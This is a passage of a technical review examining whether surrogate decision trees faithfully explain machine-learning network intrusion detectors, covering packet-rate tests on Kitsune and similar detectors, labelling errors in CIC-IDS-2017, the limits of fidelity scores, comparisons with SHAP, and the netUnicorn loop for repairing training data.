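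The comparison is still imperfect, because some benign packets in the altered recordings received unusually high scores. Jacobs and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suspect that moving the attack packets also changed the statistics for the ordinary traffic around them. This is plausible, since every one of Kitsune's features depends on the fading counts. If they are right, the test changed more than the speed of the attack. The high scores also mean that an operator would have to deal with false alarms as well as missed attacks.

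A lower score isn't always a mistake. A volume detector can reasonably ignore a flood at an ordinary packet rate, because traffic at that rate is hardly a flood. But a slow scan still finds vulnerable devices, so the result counts against Kitsune as a detector of Mirai's scanning. Jacobs and colleagues limit their conclusion to Mirai.

### The same test on three other detectors

In the February 2025 version of their study, Kumar and Thing extended the packet-rate test to HorusEye, ENIDrift and HELAD. For Kitsune, they restate what Jacobs and colleagues found, so that row of the table is not an independent replication.

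| Detector | Effect of slower attack traffic on the score | Kumar and Thing's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | falls to benign levels | vulnerable |
| HorusEye | falls, but less than Kitsune's | vulnerable to a lesser extent |
| ENIDrift | no clear pattern | inconclusive |
| HELAD | hardly changes | not vulnerable to a significant extent |

HorusEye's developers had anticipated the problem. They considered the Mirai traffic too frequent to resemble a real infection, so for their own evaluation they randomly reduced it to 40,000 packets, about one-sixteenth of the total in the attack period.

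The ENIDrift result may be due to which packets were plotted. Kumar and Thing plot its scores for the first 120,000 packets of each recording, and the benign period of the Mirai recording is about 120,000 packets long. If they counted from the beginning of the recording, these scores cover almost no attack traffic, and slowing the attack could not have affected them. For HorusEye and HELAD, they plot the first 200,000 packets, which would include some of the attack.

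HELAD's steady scores may not be a strength, because a detector that gave every input the same score would also pass this test. The surrogate trees for HELAD had an R-squared of exactly 0.0, which could mean that its outputs were constant on the scoring data. Kumar and Thing's explanation is that HELAD combines an autoencoder's error with an LSTM's predictions, and that the LSTM's part may be large enough to mask the autoencoder's. A steady score is a strength only if the detector gives the original attack a high score, so the test should report detection rates on the original and altered traffic as well as changes in the score.

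Kumar and Thing suggest that Kitsune is more sensitive than HorusEye because it has many autoencoders and HorusEye has one. The comparison doesn't support this explanation, because the four detectors differ in too many other ways. For example, ENIDrift also has an ensemble of autoencoders, but it uses different features and updates the ensemble as the traffic changes. A direct test would compare Kitsune with a version that has only one autoencoder.

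### Two potential cases

Jacobs and colleagues list two more models with "potential" out-of-distribution problems. They suspected these problems from the models' trees but did not build altered traffic to confirm them.

One version of nPrintML identifies a computer's operating system from its packets. Its tree mostly uses the time-to-live field and the TCP window size, which do differ between Windows, Linux and macOS, so the tree largely supports the developers' account of the model. The exception, which Jacobs describes in his thesis, is how the model distinguishes Kali Linux from ordinary Linux. Both systems start the time-to-live field at 64, but the Kali machines were outside the recorded network, so their packets arrived with a value of 62, which changes the second bit from 1 to 0. The model therefore separates the two systems by the machines' location, and would presumably confuse them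 if the machines swapped places. nPrintML's developers had left the Kali samples out of their own results because there were too few of them.

The other is Pensieve, the video-streaming system. Its tree relies heavily on the previous video quality and the amount of video in the buffer. Pensieve rarely chooses 1,200 kilobits per second, and rarely goes above 1,850. A useful test would be whether Pensieve makes good use of much faster connections, because the data for this case came from a mobile network. The tree may be a poor guide to its behavior on those connections, since Jacobs found that the tree matched Pensieve's performance most closely on links of 1,850 kilobits per second or less. He also reports a fidelity of 0.90 for the tree, whereas the original paper lists 0.99.

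### When the dataset is wrong

A detector can fail on new traffic because it learned poorly from its training data or because the data itself was flawed. The Heartbleed forest, both versions of nPrintML and half of Kumar and Thing's fidelity results rely on CIC-IDS-2017, so errors in that dataset affect much of the evidence about surrogate trees.

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2017* page describes five days of traffic from July 2017. The background traffic simulated the behaviour of 25 users. Monday's traffic was entirely benign, and the attacks ran from Tuesday to Friday. The institute's program, CICFlowMeter, turned the packets into flows. Engelen and colleagues read the program's code and inspected the raw traffic, and found errors at almost every stage.

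A TCP connection ends properly when both sides have sent a closing message, but CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first one. The few remaining packets became a separate flow with the same label. These leftover flows make up 25.9% of the dataset and contain nothing that identifies an attack. A random forest still learned to distinguish the leftovers of different attacks, using features such as header length that reflect quirks of the attack tools.

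The labels are a separate problem, because the institute labelled a flow as an attack if it passed between the attacker and the victim during a certain period, whatever it contained. Many such flows are failed or empty connections. For example, about two in three of the infected machines' attempts to reach the botnet's controller were rejected, but the dataset still labels them as botnet traffic. The forest therefore learned to recognise rejected connections. A surrogate tree for this forest could well have a rule about TCP resets, and an expert would rightly find it suspicious, even though the forest had learned its labels correctly.

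The DoS Hulk attack, which accounts for 230,124 flows in the original data, doesn't work. It is supposed to tie up a web server by keeping connections open, but the version used for the dataset asks the server to close them.

Engelen and colleagues repaired the program, gave empty attack flows a separate "attempted" label, and retrained the forest with those flows counted as benign.

| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
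|---|---|---|---|---|
| botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Heartbleed | 11 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| all classes, weighted by size | | | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weighted average is the same before and after, so it doesn't show that more than a fifth of the data needed repair. The improvement for Heartbleed means little, because there are only about three test flows and a single one can change the score that much. They count 128,022 DDoS flows in the whole original dataset, so the 680,000 that Jacobs and colleagues report for a quarter of it must be a mistake.

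Other reviews agree that the problem is serious. Liu, Engelen and colleagues examined both CIC-IDS-2017 and its 2018 successor in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022). Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues found in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* (2022) that the errors significantly affect detectors' measured performance. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) also reports duplicated features and wrongly identified protocols. Several repaired versions are now available, and the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) names Improved CIC-IDS2017 and LYCOS-IDS2017.

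Even the patched CICFlowMeter still ends long flows differently from NetFlow and other standard tools, according to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024). A detector that relies on a flow's duration or total gaps, as the Heartbleed forest apparently did, could therefore receive different values in service for an identical attack.

### When the dataset is correct but narrow

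A correctly labelled dataset can still lack variety. Engelen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the institute had run each attack tool with more than one configuration, and they warn that a detector trained on one configuration may not recognise another. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) reports that flows from the same user in CIC-IDS-2017 are very similar, and that a model as simple as a decision tree can separate the attacks perfectly.

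Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, measured the consequences on a corrected version of the dataset. Zaro first removed exact duplicates and any flows whose features appeared under more than one label, which left only 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with 159,023 in the version by Engelen and colleagues. Zaro then trained four kinds of detector to separate attacks from benign traffic, each with its threshold set to raise false alarms on about 1% of benign flows. In one experiment, Zaro trained the detectors on all six attack families. In the other, Zaro left one family at a time out of training and tested the detectors on it.

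| Detector | Attacks detected, family known | Attacks detected, family left out |
|---|---|---|
| random forest | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (trees built in sequence) | 100.0% | 40.2% |
| convolutional network | 99.9% | 25.8% |
| transformer | 99.9% | 22.8% |

This test is harder than the Heartbleed one because the whole family is new, not just a variant, but easier because the detectors only choose between "attack" and "benign" and any alarm counts as a success. It needs no new recordings, so an analyst who can't safely run attacks can still use it if retraining is possible. Zaro had to leave Heartbleed out because its 11 flows were too few.

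The drop in detection must be partly due to the training data, because every detector did much worse when trained without examples of the family. The model matters too, since the random forest detected about three times as many of the unfamiliar attacks as the transformer did from the same flows. Known labelling errors can't explain most of the drop, because Zaro used corrected data.

An analyst who finds a suspicious rule in a surrogate tree can make similar comparisons. If the rule disappears when the same kind of model is retrained on corrected data, the original data was probably wrong. If it remains, and other kinds of model trained on the same data fail on the same new traffic, the data is probably too narrow. If only one kind of model fails, its design or training is worth examining. For Heartbleed, the evidence suggests that the data is too narrow. The corrected versions still have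 the same 11 flows, and a model could not learn from them that the attack also works over a short connection.

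## Why a faithful tree can still mislead

Fidelity measures whether a tree matches the black box's outputs on a particular set of inputs, not whether it reaches them for the same reasons. A tree can therefore score perfectly while testing a feature that the model ignores.

### Same outputs, different features

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 flows. The 300 attacks are all fast (more than 100 packets per second) and come from outside the network. The 700 benign flows are all slow and start inside it. A detector trained on this data looks only at a flow's origin and flags everything from outside. When someone fits a surrogate tree, packet rate and origin split the detector's outputs equally well, so CART has no basis for preferring either and may settle on packet rate:

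```
packets per second > 100    -> attack
packets per second <= 100   -> benign
```

| Kind of flow | Number in the dataset | Detector | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast, from outside | 300 | attack | attack |
| slow, from inside | 700 | benign | benign |
| fast, from inside | 0 | benign | attack |
| slow, from outside | 0 | attack | benign |

The tree's fidelity is 1, and would also be 1 on held-out data from the same source. An expert would find the rule sensible for floods and might approve the detector. Once deployed, the detector would miss an infected office computer flooding the network and would raise an alarm whenever a customer visited the company's website. If a fifth of the real traffic belonged to the two kinds of flow missing from the dataset, the tree and the detector would agree on only 80% of that traffic.

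The tree can test the wrong feature only because the dataset lacks some combinations of feature values. If two models gave the same output for every possible input, they would depend on the same features, since any change that altered one model's output would alter the other's in the same way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) therefore distinguishes empirical fidelity, which is measured on a finite set of points, from fidelity over the whole domain of interest. Trustee's score measures empirical fidelity.

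Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, use a similar construction to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. They draw one feature from a bell curve and make a second feature an exact copy of it. The black box tests whether the copy is at least 0, and the explanation tests whether the original is. Their outputs always match on this data, even though they use different features.

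Published detectors show the same problem. The VPN tree matched the network's decision on every test sample, but changing the three bytes the tree checks did not change the network's score. The Heartbleed tree splits on packet length, but the forest missed all 1,000 new attacks even though their packet lengths were about the same as before.

### How far outputs and reasons can diverge

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for language models. To find out when researchers can learn about a closed model by studying an open one, they compared eleven models in pairs. In the main experiment, they asked 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much each deletion changed the model's preference.

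The median squared correlation between pairs of models was 0.718 for the answers but only 0.451 for the effects of the deletions. Models that largely agreed on the answers could therefore respond to different parts of the text. Nobody had trained these models to copy one another, so the figures don't predict how a surrogate tree would perform. Squared correlation is also more lenient than the R-squared used for Trustee, because differences in scale and offset don't lower it.

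Some of the agreement on answers came from the easy distinction between yes and no. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 when Chlenski and colleagues split the questions by correct answer. Among questions that both models answered correctly, the gap between answers and reasons could reverse. A tree's fidelity can likewise come mostly from one easy distinction.

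### Should a readable model replace the black box?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to using surrogates for high-stakes decisions at all. She argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. If users can't tell whether a given explanation is correct, they can't know whether to trust the explanation or the model.

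Rudin also warns that an explanation can closely match a model's outputs while using completely different features. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates for US courts how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the surrogate made the program look worse than it was, whereas the tree in the flood example makes a bad detector look good. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

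Rudin recommends training a readable model instead, and disputes the common belief that this necessarily reduces accuracy. When the data consists of meaningful, well-prepared features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. For example, three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model has similar accuracy.

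Jacobs and colleagues reply that finding the important patterns in data as rich as network traffic increasingly requires trained black boxes. They also use the tree more narrowly, to find faults. False reassurance is more dangerous than false suspicion, which does little harm if someone tests it on the black box before acting on it. People have little reason to test a rule that looks sensible, so the detector in the flood example could pass an inspection.

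The strength of their reply depends on the detector's inputs. Flow statistics, such as the 78 features in CIC-IDS-2017, are close to the meaningful features Rudin has in mind. Jerabek and colleagues found that a very simple method nearly matched the best published result on that dataset. The case for black boxes is stronger when the input is raw packet bytes, as it is for the VPN classifier.

But the VPN classifier also supports a counter-reply from Rudin's side. If a tree with three questions reproduces all of the network's test decisions, one could deploy the tree instead and get the same results on that data. The dataset then provides no evidence that a neural network is needed. Either the task is easy or, as in this case, the dataset contains a shortcut, which would make the tree a poor VPN detector too. The counter-reply is also weaker for larger trees, because replacing the CIC-IDS-2017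 random forest with its 899-node surrogate would only replace one unreadable model with another.

The way to find out whether a readable model is good enough is to train it on the true labels. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a surrogate's accuracy can be misleading for this purpose. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted two linear models, one to the true costs and one to the network's outputs.

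| Model | R-squared against the true costs |
|---|---|
| neural network | 0.87 |
| linear model trained on the true costs | 0.78 |
| linear surrogate | 0.67 |

The surrogate's fidelity was 0.92, yet it predicted the costs worse than the ordinary linear model. Judged by the surrogate, a linear model's R-squared would seem to be 0.20 lower than the network's, when the real difference is 0.09. The gap between the two linear models is surprisingly large. If each were the best fit to its target on the same data, the gap would mean that a linear formula could predict about 85% of the network's squared error, so details of the training or the data split may have contributed.

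### How people respond to a reassuring explanation

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether high-fidelity explanations mislead people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States and asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use. The students most often chose prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court as features to use, and race and gender as features to exclude.

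Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender, which the students wanted left out, and neither of the features they wanted included. The model was a readable set of rules, so it could be shown directly to some participants. They fitted three explanations to it with nearly equal fidelity and randomly assigned each of 41 students to see either the model or one explanation. They asked each student whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

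| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| the model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| explanation with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| explanation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| explanation with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

The students' trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules, even though the instructions warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each group had only about ten people, but a difference as large as the one between 9.1% and 70% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

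The participants weren't security experts and the task didn't involve network traffic, but a network engineer who sees packet rate at the root of a tree might make the same mistake. Someone who wants a model approved can also make its explanation look harmless, so auditors should fit their own tree instead of accepting the vendor's.

### Comparing the tree with SHAP

SHAP explains a single prediction by dividing its difference from the model's average prediction among the input features. Each feature's share is the change in the output when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

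SHAP estimates these shares by querying the model on mixtures of feature values from different samples. In the flood example, these mixtures would include slow flows from outside, and the queries would show that only origin changes the detector's output, which the tree didn't show. But real features constrain each other, so many of the mixtures describe traffic that can't exist. A detector's response to them may reveal little about how it treats real flows.

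Kumar and Thing propose a score for how well SHAP and a Trustee tree agree. They take the samples that follow one branch of the tree, run SHAP on them, and rank the features by their average absolute share. The score is

agreement = features on the branch that SHAP also ranks near the top / all features on the branch

If a branch tests six features and SHAP ranks one of them near the top, the score is 1/6, or 0.167. Kumar and Thing averaged the scores of several branches on the Mirai recording, using only branches with at least 300 samples.

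| Detector | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.167 |
| HorusEye | 0.381 |
| ENIDrift | 0.0 |

HELAD has no score because SHAP ran out of memory on a large sample and training took too long on a smaller one.

Low agreement between the tree and SHAP doesn't show which is wrong, partly because they treat related features differently. A tree often includes only one of two near-duplicate features, while SHAP can give both a large share of the importance if the model uses both. Kitsune has many such pairs because it computes the same features over five time windows. If the tree tested the packet count over ten seconds and the SHAP list had the count over one minute, their agreement would be 0, even though both features measure traffic volume.

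*Using Explainable AI for Neural Network-Based Network Attack Detection* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example. Its neural network detects DNS cache poisoning, in which an attacker sends false answers to domain-name lookups. The researchers used Trustee to fit a tree to the network, then ran SHAP on 100 samples from the tree's largest benign branch. For nearly all of these samples, the six features on the branch pushed the network towards "benign", as the tree implied. However, only one of the six was among SHAP's top ten features.

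The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because all ten of SHAP's top features are individual bits of the time-to-live field, and so are four of the six features on the branch. Either explanation would prompt an expert to check whether the network relies on where packets come from.

Zou and colleagues add that "important" has a different meaning in each method. A feature is important in the tree if it separates attacks from benign traffic, and important in SHAP if it contributes a lot to the output for the chosen samples. They also fitted the tree to 18,634 samples, which are not the same data used for the SHAP result. They conclude that the comparison can't show which explanation is better.

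HorusEye's score of 0.381 is the highest of the three, and Kumar and Thing describe its explanations as agreeing. But its unpruned tree has negative fidelity and its pruned tree has no features to compare, so the score must come from another tree. Overlap with SHAP can't validate a tree that doesn't copy the model.

### What decision trees represent poorly

A tree can also mislead because each question tests a single feature, so every boundary is parallel to an axis. Suppose a detector flags any flow that sends more bytes than it receives. If both quantities are scaled from 0 to 1, the detector's boundary is a diagonal line, which the tree has to approximate with steps.

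If flows are spread evenly over this square, a tree that cuts it into n vertical strips, with one threshold in each, has 2n leaves and disagrees with the detector on 1/(4n) of the flows. The disagreement is 5% with ten leaves and 0.5% with 100 leaves. At 100 leaves, the expert sees a long list of thresholds instead of one comparison. Adding a column for bytes sent minus bytes received would let the tree express the rule in a single split.

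Smooth scores cause a similar problem, because a regression tree predicts a constant within each leaf. Suppose an anomaly score is the sum of five independent features, each spread evenly over the same range. A tree that cuts every feature into three equal intervals needs 3⁵ = 243 leaves, and its R-squared is only 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. A linear formula with five coefficients could reproduce the score exactly.

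Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared an ordinary tree, a linear model and a tree with soft splits as local surrogates for a neural network. Soft splits replace each yes-or-no question with a gradual transition.

| Dataset | Ordinary tree | Linear | Soft splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.562 | 0.886 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.506 | 0.865 | 0.713 |
| California Housing | 0.890 | 0.297 | 0.960 |

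These are average local R-squared scores, so they don't show how well each method would copy the whole network. The linear surrogate beat the ordinary tree on only two of the eight datasets, Diabetes and Ames Housing. Soft splits beat ordinary splits on all eight, but their gradual transitions are harder to read as rules.

A tree can compensate for its rigid shape by growing larger, but Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* that this defeats the purpose of an intelligible surrogate. They instead build sets of rules that don't all have to begin with the same root question, which gives each rule more freedom.

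Neither a bigger tree nor a different kind of rule helps when the features have no meaning, as with the 200 numbers that ENIDrift calculates for each packet. An auditor can still alter the original packets and see how ENIDrift's output changes.

### Checks that narrow the gap

A tree can use the wrong feature only where the data lacks certain combinations of feature values, so the most useful checks add some of those combinations. The simplest check is to measure fidelity again on altered data. In the flood example, an analyst could give the fast flows internal addresses and run both models on them. The tree would still label every altered flow an attack, while the detector would label them all benign, so fidelity on these flows would be 0.

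Fidelity can also fall in unusual parts of real data. In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California housing data from the middle 80% of incomes and copied it with a linear surrogate. Fidelity was about 0.65 on homes in that range and on the 10% with the highest incomes, but only 0.289 on the 10% with the lowest. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network's more complicated behaviour there, although R-squared also falls when the outputs vary less.

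An analyst can also check whether the tree and the black box respond the same way to the same change, for example by moving a flow just across one of the tree's thresholds and seeing whether the black box's output changes too. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes two broader versions of this test. One runs a tool such as SHAP on both models and compares their top features. This is fairer than comparing SHAP's list with the tree's branches, because it measures importance the same way for both models. The other compares the two models' counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change a model's output.

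Fitting several trees with nearly equal fidelity also helps. If the analyst withholds packet rate from the tree in the flood example, CART will split on origin and again reach a fidelity of 1. An expert who sees both trees can tell that the data don't show which feature the detector uses, and knows to alter those two features in the next test. Lakkaraju and Bastani found some support for this approach. They let the six remaining law students explore several explanations of the biased bail model, and only one of the six trusted the model.

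The last check is to query the model on inputs from outside the dataset, which Trustee doesn't do because it resamples the data it already has. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested how much such queries can reveal. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke, then made 24 flawed copies, each with one planted fault, such as a reversed risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited every model three times. It could write code to query each model but couldn't look inside it.

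GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, and a script written to look for the same kinds of fault found all 24. Astra's surrogate formulas were more faithful than a human analyst's, with a mean R-squared of 0.976 compared with 0.959, but they were also much longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42.

The audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that could be checked against the models, 60% failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these were real but small effects, while 15% of the 1,089 weren't found in the model at all. Each suspicion from fresh queries therefore needs its own test, like a suspicious branch in a tree.

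New queries are harder to design for a traffic detector than for the stroke models, which had 25 documented inputs. The prompt in that case also told GPT-6 Astra which three kinds of problem to report. A traffic detector may have thousands of inputs, and an invented flow must follow the rules of its protocol, or the detector's answer won't show how it would treat real traffic.

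## Repairing the data and the model after a bias is found

When tests confirm that a detector relies on an artefact, its developers can change its inputs, its training data or what they use it for. Most of these changes address only the fault already found.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the feature | the model can't use that column any more | other columns that carry the same information |
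| Change the representation | faults in how the input is laid out or encoded | differences that are really in the recorded traffic |
| Rebalance the classes | too little weight on rare attacks | every shortcut, since the added flows imitate the old ones |
| Collect new data | the link between the artefact and the label | links that nobody noticed, and artefacts of the new recordings |
| Narrow the claimed use | the claim, not the model | the whole fault, outside the stated conditions |
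| Do not deploy | the risk from this model | the need for a detector |

Dropping a feature is the easiest remedy, but other features often carry the same information, as header length did for window size in the invented mining detector. A new representation would remove the VPN classifier's misaligned headers, but the classifier would still have access to ports and addresses. Narrowing the claim can also be reasonable. Kitsune, for example, may be a useful alarm for unusual traffic volume even though it misses slow scans. It is better not to deploy the model if nobody can produce better traffic data or if a fixed threshold would do the same job.

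Collecting new data is the only remedy that gives the model new evidence about the attack. It also takes the most work, because somebody has to run attacks on a real network, and do it again if the retrained model learns another shortcut.

### The closed loop

Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of netUnicorn*, propose making this repetition routine. Their procedure is a loop:

1. Generate labelled traffic and train a model on it.
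2. Extract a surrogate tree with Trustee, or apply another explanation tool.
3. Have an expert look for rules that don't fit the task and trace them to the way the traffic was generated.
4. Change how the traffic is generated, so that the artefact no longer goes with the label.
5. Collect a new dataset, retrain the model and return to step 2.

Some researchers want the new traffic used to repair a dataset to come from real machines on a real network. Editing recorded flows can produce combinations that no protocol allows. Traffic captured from strangers is hard to label, but experimenters who launch the attacks themselves know which flows are malicious.

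netUnicorn is the platform that makes the loop affordable. An experimenter combines small tasks, such as starting a web server or recording packets, into a pipeline and assigns it to a group of machines. The platform then installs the software and runs the tasks, whether the machines are on a campus or in a commercial cloud. The experiment described below took 80 lines of code, and its two revisions took 10 and 20 more. That count leaves out the connections to each infrastructure, which the team had already written. Experiments that depend on particular devices with closed firmware, as many studies of household gadgets do, are hard to run this way.

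### Detecting password guessing

In the main example, the program Patator tries common passwords on a web service while other machines log in with valid credentials. Beltiukov and colleagues generated the training traffic on the campus network of the University of California, Santa Barbara, using more than 40 small computers in places such as the library and dormitories. They used CICFlowMeter to turn each flow into 84 features and trained four kinds of model on them: a basic neural network, gradient boosting (trees built in sequence), a random forest and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. They then tested the models on traffic from three commercial clouds.

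In round 1, all four models had a perfect F1 score on campus and scored between 0.56 and 0.66 in the clouds. The root of each surrogate tree tested whether the time-to-live value was at most 63. As with nPrintML, this field indicated where a machine was. Nearly all the benign machines on the flat campus network had the same value, so the models treated other values as signs of an attack. Most of their errors in the clouds were false alarms.

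In the second round, the team collected a new dataset using a more diverse mix of machines for both kinds of traffic. The trees now split first on the attacked server's initial window size. According to the class shares in an earlier version of the paper (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), this split alone separated all but about 1% of the flows. An overloaded server may announce a smaller window, so the feature could be a weak sign of password guessing, but it shouldn't decide nearly every case.

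In the third round, the team changed Patator to open a new connection for every guess, which slowed the attack. They also added more benign traffic, with more variety. The top features in the new trees were the average size of the client's segments and two measures of how much packet lengths vary. An expert would expect these features to help, because repeated login attempts look alike.

| Model | Round 1, campus | Round 1, clouds | Round 2, campus | Round 2, clouds | Round 3, campus | Round 3, clouds |
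|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic neural network | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| TabNet | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The campus scores fell as the cloud scores rose, which makes sense if the models had lost an easy way to tell the classes apart. By round 3, both neural networks scored higher on the cloud traffic than on traffic from the campus network they were trained on, probably because the cloud traffic was easier to classify.

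All the cloud scores in the table come from one fixed test set. Beltiukov and colleagues repeated the experiment with three of the models, this time collecting new test sets in every round with the same changes as in training. The cloud scores again rose, from 0.66–0.71 to 0.67–0.75 and then 0.92–0.94. In a mixed setting, with the server in a cloud and the other machines on campus, they rose from 0.32–0.59 to 0.57–0.82 and then 0.93–0.94.

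Each version has a weakness. The round 3 cloud scores are identical in both, so the fixed test set was probably the one from round 3. If so, the earlier models were tested on the slower attack without having been trained on it, and some of their errors were unrelated to the two shortcuts. Matching test sets avoid this problem, but the share of attacks in the cloud test set then rose from about 10% to 27%, which alone can raise F1. For example, a detector that catches every attack and raises a false alarm on 11% of benign flows would have an attack-class F1 of 0.66 on the first of these test sets and 0.87 on the last. Because both versions show a large gain despite having different weaknesses, the models very likely did generalise better, though it is uncertain by how much.

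### Did the tree make the difference?

Beltiukov and colleagues compared the loop with four other ways of improving the data. The first was to collect more traffic with the original settings, doubling the dataset each time. The second added random noise to the suspect feature, and the third dropped that feature. The fourth was SYMPROD, which creates artificial flows by interpolation until the classes are the same size. The table gives the cloud F1, averaged here over the four models.

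| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dataset as collected | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| more traffic, original settings | 0.54 | 0.73 | not run |
| noise in the suspect feature | 0.67 | 0.78 | not run |
| suspect feature dropped | 0.72 | 0.75 | not run |
| SYMPROD | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

Their conclusion that the other methods perform poorly in every round is too strong. Dropping the window size in round 2 brought the basic neural network to 0.91 and TabNet to 0.89, close to their scores after another round of collection. It left gradient boosting at 0.58 and the random forest at 0.63, both lower than before, perhaps because those models relied on a substitute for it. SYMPROD matched the loop in round 3, but only because it started from the dataset the loop had produced.

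Better class balance is unlikely to explain the improvement. Attacks rose from about 15% of the training flows in round 1 to 39% in round 3, but balancing the classes artificially with SYMPROD made almost no difference in rounds 1 and 2.

The comparison with more traffic from the original settings tests whether a larger dataset alone would have been enough. The extra traffic didn't help in round 1, but the comparison stopped far below the size of the final dataset. The campus training set grew from about 6,600 flows to 15,400 and then 150,000, whereas doubling the first dataset twice would give about 26,000 flows and doubling the second once would give about 31,000.

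The experiments lack a dataset as large and as varied as the final one but collected by people who hadn't seen a tree. A networking researcher who was simply asked to vary the machines, the pace of the attack and the benign tasks might have produced much the same traffic. Most of the improvement came in round 3, which changed much more than the window size that the tree had pointed to. In a separate test, adding traffic from the mixed campus and cloud setting raised the final scores by another 0.01 to 0.04. That traffic was added because it resembled the target environment, a similarity that can be recognized without a tree.

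A fair test would start with one base dataset and add the same number of flows in three ways: with the original settings, with variety chosen by experts who haven't seen the tree, and with variety chosen by experts who have. Similar controls in other fields have given mixed results. In *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance* (2026), a study of robot arms, extra data collected without guidance raised the success rate by 5.3 percentage points, and guided collection on the same budget raised it by a further 12.8. In *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026), a study of camouflaged-object detection, the training sets shared one pool of images and differed only in what was added. Targeting the detector's weak spots didn't help.

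Even if guidance helps, it need not come from a surrogate tree. LIME and SHAP, applied to 100 random samples, ranked time-to-live first in every one, and they also identified the window size in round 2. Beltiukov and colleagues prefer Trustee because a list of local explanations takes further work to turn into a conclusion about the whole model. Trustee does save that work, but the top of its tree was the same for all four models in each of the first two rounds, even though their cloud scores in round 2 ranged from 0.61 to 0.78. The trees seem to have described the easiest split in the dataset at least as much as they described any particular model, which may be enough for repairing a dataset.

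### When to stop

After round 3, Beltiukov and colleagues saw no obvious shortcut in the trees. They write that they "cannot guarantee" the models are free of other biases, and that improving the data further would take closer scrutiny of the trees and possibly more rounds. The loop has no clear stopping point, because removing one shortcut can expose another that did not appear in the previous tree.

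Their next experiment found a fault that the final trees had not revealed. They replaced Patator with Hydra, another password-guessing program, and the models' F1 on campus traffic fell to between 0.81 and 0.87 because they missed more attacks. Retraining on a mixture of both programs raised F1 to between 0.91 and 0.96. These scores don't show how well the retrained models would detect attacks from a third program, because their training data included Hydra.

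The last repair may have introduced a new artefact. The modified Patator opens a new connection for every guess, so each attack flow holds a single login attempt. Small, uniform packets could therefore be a trait of the modified tool and less typical of programs that make many guesses over one connection. Testing the final models on traffic from the original Patator would be an easy way to check.

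A sensible-looking tree is thus a weak reason to stop making repairs. Beltiukov and colleagues also cite the model's poor scores in the cloud test environment as one reason for calling the window size a shortcut. Using test scores this way is good for finding faults, but a test environment is no longer entirely unseen once its results influence what data to collect next. Many developers won't have such scores. *A NetAI Manifesto (Part II)* (Willinger, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes netUnicorn as a method for cases where nobody can collect training data from the network that will use the model.

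A better stopping rule is to set aside some environments and attack tools at the start, and test on them only after the loop ends. Even if a detector passes in ten environments picked at random from those where it might run, it could fail in up to 26% of all such environments, at 95% confidence.

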